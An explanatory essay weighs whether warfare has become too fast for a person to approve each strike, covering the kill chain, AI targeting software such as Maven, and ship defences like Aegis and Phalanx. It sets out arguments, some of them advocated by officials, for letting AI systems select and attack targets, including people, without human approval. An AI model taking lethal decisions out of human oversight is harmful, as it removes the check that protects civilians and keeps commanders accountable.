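# Whether war has become too fast for a human to approve each strike

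## How a strike is approved and where the time goes

Per-engagement approval means that a person authorises each use of military force separately, before anyone releases the weapon. An engagement is one use of force against a single target or a tight group of targets that the attacker treats as a unit, for example a missile fired at a radar or a salvo fired at a few tanks parked together. Large numbers of drones, missile salvos and software that finds targets have put this practice in doubt. Some military leaders and analysts say engagements now come too fast for people to approve each one. Others say this is true only in the last moments of defence against incoming missiles and drones. A third group says the side complaining about the pace has largely chosen it.

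Most of the work of approving a strike comes before the final yes or no, and software has made the most difference in that earlier work.

### One target, step by step

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, explains for the Modern War Institute at West Point that US joint forces count six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), while the Army counts four (decide, detect, deliver, assess). The tasks matter more than the labels, and they are easiest to see with one target, such as a missile launcher on a truck parked at the edge of a wood.

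Somebody first has to find the launcher. For years, cameras outnumbered the people who could watch the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of Maxar's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir builds for the US military, now searches the imagery first, and a computer-vision model marks the truck with a yellow box. An analyst still has to confirm that the marked truck is a launcher and not a timber lorry.

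To identify the truck, staff compare the image with radar, intercepted signals and earlier reports. They also fix its position precisely enough for a weapon and keep watching it, because if they lose it they will probably have to locate it again. Software has greatly shortened this step. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme behind Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

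Next, someone nominates the truck, which means proposing it for attack. Software can also make nominations. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes a Pentagon demonstration in which three mouse clicks moved a detection into the targeting process. The presenter said that before Maven, getting from detection to strike involved eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

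The next step is to check whether the truck is on the no-strike list or beside something that is, whether it is a lawful military objective, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and at whom a force may fire, must also allow the attack. Crifasi wants software to assist with these judgments and people to keep making them. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, this is already the practice: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides.

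A specialist called a weaponeer picks a munition that will destroy the truck and, if possible, leave the farm behind it standing. Maven can rank the available aircraft and launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, so this step now takes less time too. A commander, or someone with authority delegated by the commander, approves the strike. The order then has to reach the crew or the weapon. After the impact, software helps estimate the damage and a person decides whether to fire again.

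Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, credits AI with cutting hours or days of planning work to seconds. The reduction in staff looks just as large. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, but the reduction is still large even after a generous allowance for that difference.

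The checks don't seem to have sped up to match. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the work behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from a hearing in Washington.

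Defense One treats the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, as a case of speed overwhelming verification. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. But the agency had about ten years to correct the record, so a slower campaign would not necessarily have spared the school.

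### Targets that wait and targets that move

How long the chain takes depends a good deal on whether the staff already knew about the target, as they do in deliberate targeting. According to Shashank Joshi of The Economist, whose account Defense One follows, that process starts when a commander asks for options. The intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike. After the weaponeer and the lawyer do their parts, planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the air units. Much of this can happen before a war starts, so a force that opens a campaign from such a list can hit a very large number of targets on the first day, having judged most of them weeks or months earlier.

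Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly, such as a truck-mounted launcher. The staff has to answer the same questions as for a planned strike, but before the launcher moves away. US practice is to settle as much as possible in advance: which targets count as urgent, who may approve an attack on them, and how much risk to civilians the commander will accept. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, its crew can carry out nearly every step from finding the target to striking it, with a much shorter approval process.

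Some details of this sequence may be out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The new edition is unpublished, and the latest public one dates from 2018, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026). The air force's targeting manual of 1 May 2026 already includes 50 revised definitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

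### Approval, loop, window and tempo

In batch approval, one decision covers several engagements. A commander might approve a list of forty buildings, or a rule, such as permission to shoot down anything that flies at the ship above a certain speed during the next hour. In both cases a person has decided, but without looking at each engagement as it arises.

A system with a human in the loop attacks only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. If the operator is too overloaded to respond, the first system does not attack and the second does.

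These terms do not exactly match the two kinds of approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, calls a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may attack single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so a human in the loop can be giving batch approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator approved what was then a single engagement, and it has since become several, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt the tanks one at a time. The Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bound a target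 group must be.

Wondrasek reads the unpublished 2026 doctrine as a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, based on the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the Bloomberg report. That may be right, but the phrase alone doesn't establish whether those actions include launching a missile or only tasks such as retasking a satellite.

The decision window is the time between having enough information to decide and the point when a decision would come too late. A bunker may leave a window of months, the launcher perhaps twenty minutes, and an incoming missile a few seconds. Sensor-to-shooter time runs from detecting a target to firing at it, so it measures how quick the attacker is. People often quote one as if it were the other. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published an article on what standard a commander must meet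 when the loop lasts under 90 seconds and an AI has written the recommendation. The 90 seconds is the pace of the force's own procedure, which the target may or may not require.

Tempo is the rate at which a force decides and acts, and commanders usually judge it against the enemy's. Tempo describes the force, while the window depends on the target and its situation. For example, an air force can double its tempo against a list of bunkers even if none of them has become more urgent to strike.

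### Proposing a target and attacking one

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or matches targets for people who decide whether to strike. Maven is the main American example. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, gave Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s.

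The two differ in whether a person decides on the proposal before the attack, and you often can't tell from the hardware alone. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly fly the whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, that makes it a semi-autonomous weapon by choice.

Decision-support software can also come close to being an autonomous weapon. Palantir's representatives told the defence publisher Janes that parts of its platform can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system completes the connection from sensor to weapon, according to Rozouvan's *Special Report*. In trials a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This is still decision support, since the strike needs that approval, but the person has very little left to do. CSIS's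 *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which can select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Members of the US House want the Pentagon to write guidelines for software that recommends or influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

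### Three ways for an approval to fail

An approval can fail because the window for a strike is too short. Suppose judging one target properly takes ten minutes and the window is two. Adding officers will not help, because ten people cannot judge one target in a tenth of the time. It helps if someone with authority delegates the decision beforehand, either by letting the crew on the spot decide or by approving a rule that a machine then applies.

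Human approval can also fail because there are too many targets, even if each of them would wait. By CSIS's count, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, with Maven's help, in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war on Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds across the whole force. If we assume that each judgment takes ten minutes and that targets arrive evenly, seven people on duty at all times can judge a thousand a day. It takes 35 to judge 5,000 a day, the number that Manson says Maven can process since the addition of large language models. Each of them needs the authority to approve strikes and the support of analysts and lawyers, so the total staff required is larger. A commander can still meet that need by adding staff, or reduce it by nominating fewer targets.

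A saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle, combines the two problems. Extra staff can divide up the missiles, but they still have only seconds to decide on each one.

An approval can also fail because the link to the weapon is cut. Nearly every drone depends on a continuous connection to its operator, and jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can break it. This can happen even when the operator has plenty of time and only one target to consider, so the remedy is a better link. If the link breaks after the operator has chosen the target, a drone that finishes the attack unaided is carrying out a human decision. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, for example, operators picked the final targets and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. If the link breaks before a target is chosen, the drone has to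 abort or choose a target itself.

An autonomous weapon avoids all three problems because it needs no approval at the moment of attack. This makes it easy to cite evidence of one problem when arguing that another makes autonomy necessary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports more autonomy on the grounds of cut links, the labour that drones require and a decision tempo too fast for human operators. It puts the labour at three to six people for each strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. They include the pilots, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander, who is the only one to approve the strike. Software that flew the drone and watched the feeds would save most of that labour, but the commander would still approve each strike.

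## The case that approving each engagement cannot keep up

In April 2021 Gen. John Murray led Army Futures Command, which develops the US Army's next weapons. That month he asked a conference on the law of war to imagine a hundred drones flying at American troops, some carrying explosives and others watching, jamming signals or relaying orders. He asked whether a person could pick out which drones to engage first, "then make 100 individual engagement decisions", according to the Association of the United States Army's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*.

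In Afghanistan, Murray had discussed strikes around a mapboard with his staff and a military lawyer, who "always got a say", according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. But once a swarm is three kilometres away, he said in remarks quoted by Asia Times, nobody has 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard. Whether one person could judge a hundred drones in time depends on how fast they fly and how long each judgment takes.

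He was more careful than some who have since made the same case. Three months earlier he had called human control over defence against swarms "not impossible, but harder", according to The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible*. He also did not present automatic defence as new. The Army's C-RAM gun, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, already fires on a radar detection without waiting for a person, and crews can switch the Patriot missile system to an automatic mode. But he had no answer for how the lawyer would get a say, and according to Breaking Defense, the speakers who followed him didn't seem to have one either.

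### Artillery fire in under a minute

Murray's command had also been testing how fast it could make an ordinary artillery strike. In the autumn of 2020 it held Project Convergence, a series of exercises at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes one run in which a satellite spotted an object, and a program called Firestorm identified it as an enemy air defence weapon, ranked it as a target the force needed to destroy, and recommended a howitzer. A commander, the first person involved, then decided to strike, and the crew fired less than a minute after the process began.

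Murray gave an even shorter time, "less than 20 seconds" from satellite to shot, in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. The traditional call for fire takes tens of minutes, which he said was probably acceptable against an enemy like Iraq but would not be against Russia or China.

These were best-case times. Developers told Fox News that the process had shortened from as much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds "in some cases". The Janes reporter Roque (2020), who watched a demonstration on 23 September, saw multiple misfires. Murray described "very immature technologies" and said people were rewriting the software every night. A commander on a test range also has much less to judge than one who has to work out whether a family lives next to the target.

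The exercises count partly against the argument. With one target at a time, the process became many times faster even though a person still approved the fire orders. But as the other steps get shorter, the approval takes up a larger share of the total time. If the commander needs 15 seconds, that is about 1 percent of a 20-minute process and three quarters of a 20-second one, so anyone who wants to go faster still will look next at the commander's approval.

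### The human as the slowest step

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made this case in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He thought people could supervise the AI, but that a side whose people tried to intervene would lose.

An opinion piece that The Cipher Brief, a national security site, published in May 2026 spells out the reasoning. It uses the OODA loop, a standard military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. AI can cut the first two steps to almost nothing. As long as a person does the deciding, though, the whole cycle runs at human speed, and an enemy who lets the machine decide could run it orders of magnitude faster. (Whether rivals really will is a separate question.)

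The author's best example comes from computer security. Software can now find a flaw in a network and write the repair, which then waits for a person to review it. Meanwhile, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first observed use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, according to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker.

The argument is weaker for artillery than for networks, because a shell takes time to arrive however quickly someone decides to fire it. A howitzer shell needs roughly a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away. With that minute added to the 20-second process above, removing the commander's 15 seconds shortens the total time by less than a fifth. The author does say that lethal force raises "questions we are not ready to answer", and argues for autonomy mainly in cyber operations.

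In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine". Approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war has undermined all three. Jamming often cuts the link, so the operator's role can end when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact. Where the link holds, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

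Carey allows for exceptions, such as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, and quieter areas where there is time to deliberate. So "effectively dead" means that approval can no longer be the main safeguard, though people still use it in some cases. But jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, which is a separate problem from a lack of time, so it is not evidence that war has become too fast for human approval.

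British ministers are considering something similar. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in Riga in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but also that "you must have the ability to take the human out" when required. He argued that adversaries won't care about having one. The two statements are compatible if the first is the rule and the second an exception, though Carey calls them a contradiction. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement", and Carns insisted that his view was consistent with it. "When required" could be limited to cases such as a missile about to hit a barracks, or it could include any conflict with an enemy who uses autonomous drones, in which case the exception could cover most of a war.

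Carns also said that 12,000 drones were in the air in 24 hours during one recent battle in Ukraine, as the UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit* reports. That is about one every seven seconds, but it counts aircraft, not decisions. Some of the drones presumably carried only cameras, and a drone that a pilot flies to its target has its own human decision-maker. The figure shows that drone warfare is enormous, but not that any one person had too many engagements to judge.

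### Why adding a person may not help

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, dispute the usual reply to these arguments, that people and machines do better together than either does alone. The second essay in their three-part series sets out the reasoning behind that reply: people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so together they have more abilities than either, and therefore they will perform better. Hill and Gerras think the last step fails. Even someone with excellent judgment can make a system worse if everything else in it runs at machine speed.

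They illustrate this with an episode of *I Love Lucy*, an American sitcom, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their hats. Hill and Gerras expect officers with a growing backlog of decisions to improvise in comparable ways. An officer might approve many of the AI's recommendations at once. This unplanned batch approval would make the officer a human on the loop, while the force still claimed to have one in the loop. Officers might also accept each recommendation with hardly a look, or change the settings without permission, such as by marking urgent decisions as routine or letting the AI handle more cases alone.

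In their account, a late decision may be worse than a bad one, because the drones and guns in such a system depend on each other's timing. One late approval means the next decision is based on outdated information, and the errors build up.

This prediction about how people behave under pressure is plausible, but the essay offers little direct evidence for it. Its evidence from an actual war is two remarks by users of Lavender, Israel's targeting software in Gaza, one of whom described spending 20 seconds on each target. The prediction also depends on an assumption that Hill and Gerras state only in passing, that the officers cannot slow the pace. In their own story, someone controls the speed of the belt, and the supervisor tells that person to speed it up after seeing no unwrapped chocolates. A headquarters working through its own list of targets may also be able to control its pace, although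 the crew of a ship under missile attack cannot.

### The argument in four premises

Put together from its various holders, the argument runs as follows.

1. In some fights, engagements come faster or in greater numbers than people can judge one by one.
2. The force cannot solve this by adding people or by gaining time.
3. Missing an engagement, or making it too late, costs more than making a wrong one.
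4. An approval given in a hurry is empty anyway, so the force loses little by dropping it.

Therefore the force should stop requiring a person to approve each engagement in those fights.

Researchers can test the first premise by measuring how long people take to judge a target and comparing that with the time available. Murray's swarm is meant to be a case where the time is clearly too short.

The second is empirical too, but the answer depends on what a force has chosen to do beforehand. Mike Hart, a retired Royal Air Force air vice-marshal, gives the fullest defence of it in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025). He writes that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011, and that a war against an equal would require hundreds. He doesn't think the alliance can find enough targeting specialists, so he wants automation to raise capacity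 more than tenfold with the same staff. Hart now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing of the kind he recommends. He attributes the shortage partly to the formal training and accreditation that specialists need. That would be a serious obstacle in the first weeks of a war, but an alliance with several years to prepare could train more of them. Much of their work is also developing targets, which software can speed up while a person still approves each strike.

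The third premise is a value judgement, although it has an empirical part. Suppose that waiting for approval means losing the engagement. Let p be the chance that the object the machine has picked is a proper target. Firing without approval is then the better choice if

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong attack).

Murray said that experimental algorithms could identify targets with about 98.8 percent accuracy, while the Army used to consider a tank gunner ready at 80 percent on flash cards. If p were 0.988, the machine should fire as long as a wrong attack was no more than about 82 times as bad as a miss. If smoke, decoys and damaged vehicles brought p down to 0.9, the limit would fall to 9. Testing can establish p, but somebody has to decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one bus full of civilians.

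The fourth premise combines an empirical question, whether hurried reviewers catch mistakes, with a value judgement about how many they must catch to justify the delay. The Cipher Brief article points out that reviewers lose much of their purpose if they don't redo the machine's work, but redoing it defeats much of the purpose of having the machine. It also grants that reviewers do catch obvious errors, including some that AI is structurally bad at recognising.

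The premise that reviewers approve everything at a glance is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that people are too slow, since a glance causes little delay. Both can be true only if a review takes long enough to lose the engagement but is too brief for the reviewer to notice anything wrong with it. That may happen, but people who make both complaints would need to show how often.

Even if human approval has become a rubber stamp, dropping it is not the only option. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group, shares the worry about rubber-stamping but wants to strengthen human approval. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defensive systems. Five seconds is very little time to judge whether a building is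 a barracks or a school, so the proposal may not prevent rubber-stamping. According to the Cipher Brief piece, a force can either slow the system or narrow its task until review is meaningful, or admit that the machine is deciding and design its controls accordingly.

### Moving the judgment earlier

Most of these people want humans to exercise judgment before the fight, when there is time, and few want to abolish it. Kendall told the same forum in 2023 that people would remain answerable for what the machines did, since "you don't enforce laws against machines", according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023). Hart wants commanders to delegate authority in advance and to adjust it like a dimmer switch, with tight control over strategic targets and full automation for something like an enemy battery about to fire.

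David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes that commanders set numerical weights for military gain, expected civilian harm and confidence in the intelligence. The machine would apply and log the weights, and the commander who set them would answer for the result. In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program a ground weapon to follow the Geneva Conventions. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he says recent AI has changed his mind. He also writes that humans are ceasing to make moment-to-moment decisions "not because anyone has chosen this", but because events leave no alternative.

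Carey proposes the most detailed scheme. A commander first chooses a program, meaning the kinds of target a weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. Captains of warships with the Aegis air defence system already choose among such programs instead of approving every intercept. But an attack drone might cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one flight, and no single program suits all three. So Carey would also divide the battlefield into cells on a map. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right certification could attack on its own for a limited period. In a cell with a hospital, a person would have to control the attack unless the drone had a higher certification. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so without a radio link it could change its behaviour at each boundary and switch to its most restrictive setting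 when the period ran out.

This is batch approval by rule, and the world may change after someone approves the rule. A family can walk into a cell that had been empty. Carey concedes that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps it drafts, provided a person still decides, but that person would again be approving a machine's proposals. The arrangement improves on approving each engagement only if there are far fewer cells than targets and the cells change more slowly, which seems likely for farmland behind a static front and much less likely in a city.

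Hill and Gerras (2024) go further than the others. In the final essay of their series, they expect military AI that makes lethal decisions itself and want the United States to lead in building it. Their safeguards are arms control and tests in which the AI has to beat the best human experts.

### From attacking machines to attacking people

After asking about the hundred drones, Murray asked whether a human in the loop was even necessary for effects "against an unmanned platform or against a machine". Warrior Maven's *Autonomous weapons may fire without humans but only on defense* reports that he had made the same distinction that January, when he asked how much human involvement "non-lethal decisions" needed. For a lethal effect on another human being, he said, a person had to be part of the decision. He believed this was well within Pentagon policy, although Breaking Defense (2024) points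 out that the policy has never required a human in the loop.

The distinction matters greatly to the third premise. Mistakenly shooting down a friendly drone costs the force only equipment, while mistakenly attacking a group of people kills them, so a p that was good enough for the first case may be far from good enough for the second. Even a rule meant for machine targets can kill people when the system misidentifies a target. In 2003, Patriot batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British pilots.

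Others have extended this conclusion less carefully. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports on a podcast in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described his dispute with the company over fully autonomous weapons. He had presented Anthropic with two scenarios, a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond and a drone swarm, which in the version he gave Pirate Wires attacks a base at night while soldiers are asleep. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each. Michael refused because he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Both of his scenarios involve shooting down machines, but the permission he wanted was much broader.

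Hart likewise begins with crewed enemy artillery and missile systems, and ends by asking NATO to train commanders, lawyers and politicians to be comfortable with sometimes having no "direct human involvement" in lethal force. Omand's main example is a warship facing a swarm, perhaps in the Strait of Hormuz, but he is also thinking of land warfare.

By July 2026 Kendall was talking explicitly about targeting people. Once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", he said, "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). This argument no longer depends on speed, because a machine that chose better would be just as preferable with a week to decide as with a second. Kendall added that you have to be confident the machine is better, but according to the Cipher Brief article, the evidence for that kind of trust does not exist for most of the autonomous systems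 now in service or under consideration.

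## The case that only close-in missile and drone defence lacks the time

Some officials and researchers think there is too little time for human approval only when a missile or drone is about to hit a ship or a base. In those cases, they would let a machine fire without waiting for a person, but they would keep human approval for attacks on buildings, launchers and people.

In the defence of a ship, geometry sets much of the decision window. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the sea until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance at which that happens, in kilometres, is roughly

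4.1 × (√h + √m),

where h is the height of the radar and m the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, it comes to about 26 kilometres. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers that in about 90 seconds, and one at three times the speed of sound in about 25. The interceptor also needs some of that time to fly out and meet it. A radar aircraft overhead can detect the missile earlier, but extra staff on the ship make no difference.

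### Who would stop at incoming weapons, and why

Pentagon policy partly reflects this view. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, exempts some human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. A participant in a conference at Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote in Lawfare that most of those present seemed to agree that automated defences such as Aegis and Patriot were necessary against sudden saturation attacks.

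*Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief article about Ukraine, recommends supervised autonomy for defence against large numbers of fast attackers, but would keep people in charge of slower decisions with more political or ethical weight. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), an essay for a NATO air power centre, Cowen and Williams want operators to give active consent unless almost no time is left. They worry that people who only watch for problems come to trust the machine and disregard evidence against it. But they have hypersonic weapons in mind, and because their exception depends only on time, it could cover launching one as well as stopping one.

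The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body most closely associated with the laws of war, takes a similar position. In 2021 it asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest, for example by confining them to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, with a person able to switch them off. A gun that fires at a missile over the open sea meets these conditions. An autonomous attack on a tank in an empty desert might meet them too, so the proposal does not limit autonomous weapons to defence.

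Speed alone would justify delegating much more than missile defence, so people who would delegate only that rely on other reasons as well. A ballistic missile is easy to recognise because almost nothing else moves like it. There are usually few civilians between a warship and the missile approaching it, and the crew can stop the system if it goes wrong.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, considers that last reason the most important. People tell him that fully autonomous weapons would not be new because Aegis, the Navy's air defence system, has operated automatically for decades. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he replies that a fair comparison would mean switching Aegis to its automatic setting, pointing the ship at enemy territory and "having everybody get off the ship".

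Firing at something that turns out not to be a missile also tends to cost much less than failing to fire at a real one. The Navy's Standard interceptors cost up to $4 million each, according to CBS News, and a destroyer costs roughly $2 billion. If those were the only costs, and every missile the crew failed to fire at sank the ship, firing would be the better choice whenever the chance of a real missile was above 0.2 percent. If only one in ten sank the ship, the threshold would be 2 percent.

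An airliner nearby changes this calculation. Suppose a wrong shot would kill 290 passengers and crew, and failing to fire at a real missile has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 300 sailors on the ship. The machine should then fire only if the target is more than 90 percent likely to be a missile. The missile is just as fast with or without the airliner, so whether to delegate depends heavily on whether civilian aircraft are nearby.

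### How a crew shares the work with Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Software sorts the targets and assigns weapons to them, and fire control equipment then helps guide the interceptor.

The crew controls the software largely through "doctrine statements". According to a Navy training text reproduced by Integrated Publishing, these let operators set the parameters the programs follow in a given tactical situation. A statement might cover anything that approaches from the north above a certain speed without sending a friendly identification signal. The captain can require permission before the system fires at such a target, or let it fire automatically. In the second case, the captain has approved a whole class of shots in advance by setting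 a rule, perhaps hours before the missile appears.

The crew can also block firing altogether. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving officer, describes a key-operated "Fire Inhibit Switch" that disables the ship's vertical launchers. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer patrolling near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission to fire, as is normal in peacetime. Supersonic missiles arrive with less than five seconds' warning and sink the ship.

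The story makes the danger vivid, but it also shows why a captain might choose that setting. As Montgomery explains, an accidental launch near the reef could look like an attack on China. The captain has to weigh that risk against the risk of a surprise attack, and can do so before the patrol, with plenty of time. (Moving the judgment earlier suits a ship better than a drone swarm, as Carey argues for the Lieber Institute, because a ship moves slowly and carries its commander with it.)

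Phalanx is a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past longer-range defences. According to Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, it can reportedly follow up to six targets at once, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at missiles without immediate human supervision. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes an operator switching on this mode when too many missiles are coming in.

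Some ships have software that coordinates several short-range defences. The Ship Self-Defense System either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and releases decoys, according to Integrated Publishing's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. The same equipment can therefore operate with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on the mode.

### Seconds in the Red Sea, two minutes in Qatar

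From late 2023 the Houthis, the militia that controls much of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Brad Cooper, then a vice admiral and deputy commander of US forces in the region, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile (Rev's transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*). The missile flies at about 3,000 miles an hour.

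Cmdr. Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same figure and added that his ship detects such missiles when they are one to two minutes away. The 9 to 15 seconds is therefore only his part of that time. The crew presumably spends much of the rest working out where the missile is going, and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

By then the Navy had shot down more than 95 Houthi drones and missiles. Judging by Cooper's and Smith's accounts, captains were deciding each shot with only seconds available. They could do so partly because they had so little left to decide. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a serving officer says that a missile coming out of Yemen at a certain speed can only be one thing, and that the answer is to "blast it out of the sky".

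The attacks also came slowly enough for a captain to deal with many of them individually. A Task & Purpose article on the destroyer USS Carney's deployment says the Houthis fired 12 attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours. That is an average of one every 43 minutes, although some may have come close together.

Drones are harder to identify. The officer said that they "just act like airplanes", which can be friendly or hostile. But a slow drone gives the crew more time. By the horizon formula, a drone flying at 100 metres and 180 kilometres an hour would take nearly 20 minutes to reach the ship after coming into radar view, though a small drone may go undetected for much of that time.

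A single exemption from human approval for both missiles and drones is harder to justify because the two threats differ. A ballistic missile gives a crew only seconds to respond but is easy to recognise. A lone drone is easier to confuse with a friendly aircraft, but it usually gives the crew longer to check. The case for firing on a lone drone automatically is therefore weak until it gets very close, or until so many others arrive that the crew cannot check them all.

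Crews select an unknown object on the radar display, try to identify it and then check again. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that this is hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft mixed with missiles and drones. Sand and heat also create false radar tracks, and crews who routinely dismiss them could mistake a missile for one.

The shortest window in these accounts came when a Houthi cruise missile got within a mile of an American destroyer before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. If the missile was flying at 280 metres per second, a typical speed, it was less than six seconds from impact. The Phalanx had to aim and hit the missile within that time, and a request for approval would have used up much of it.

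Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 show how much the time defenders have to respond depends on distance. In April Iran fired about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, by the Israeli military's count. The drones took hours to arrive and the ballistic missiles about 12 minutes, so defenders who had detected the launches had much longer than a captain in the Red Sea. But they had to deal with many ballistic missiles at nearly the same time.

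In June 2025 Iran attacked Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Patriot crews knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds to either succeed or fail" (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*). About 44 soldiers remained on the base. The crew outside turned a key that gave control of the missiles to a lieutenant, aged 25 or 26, in the command vehicle.

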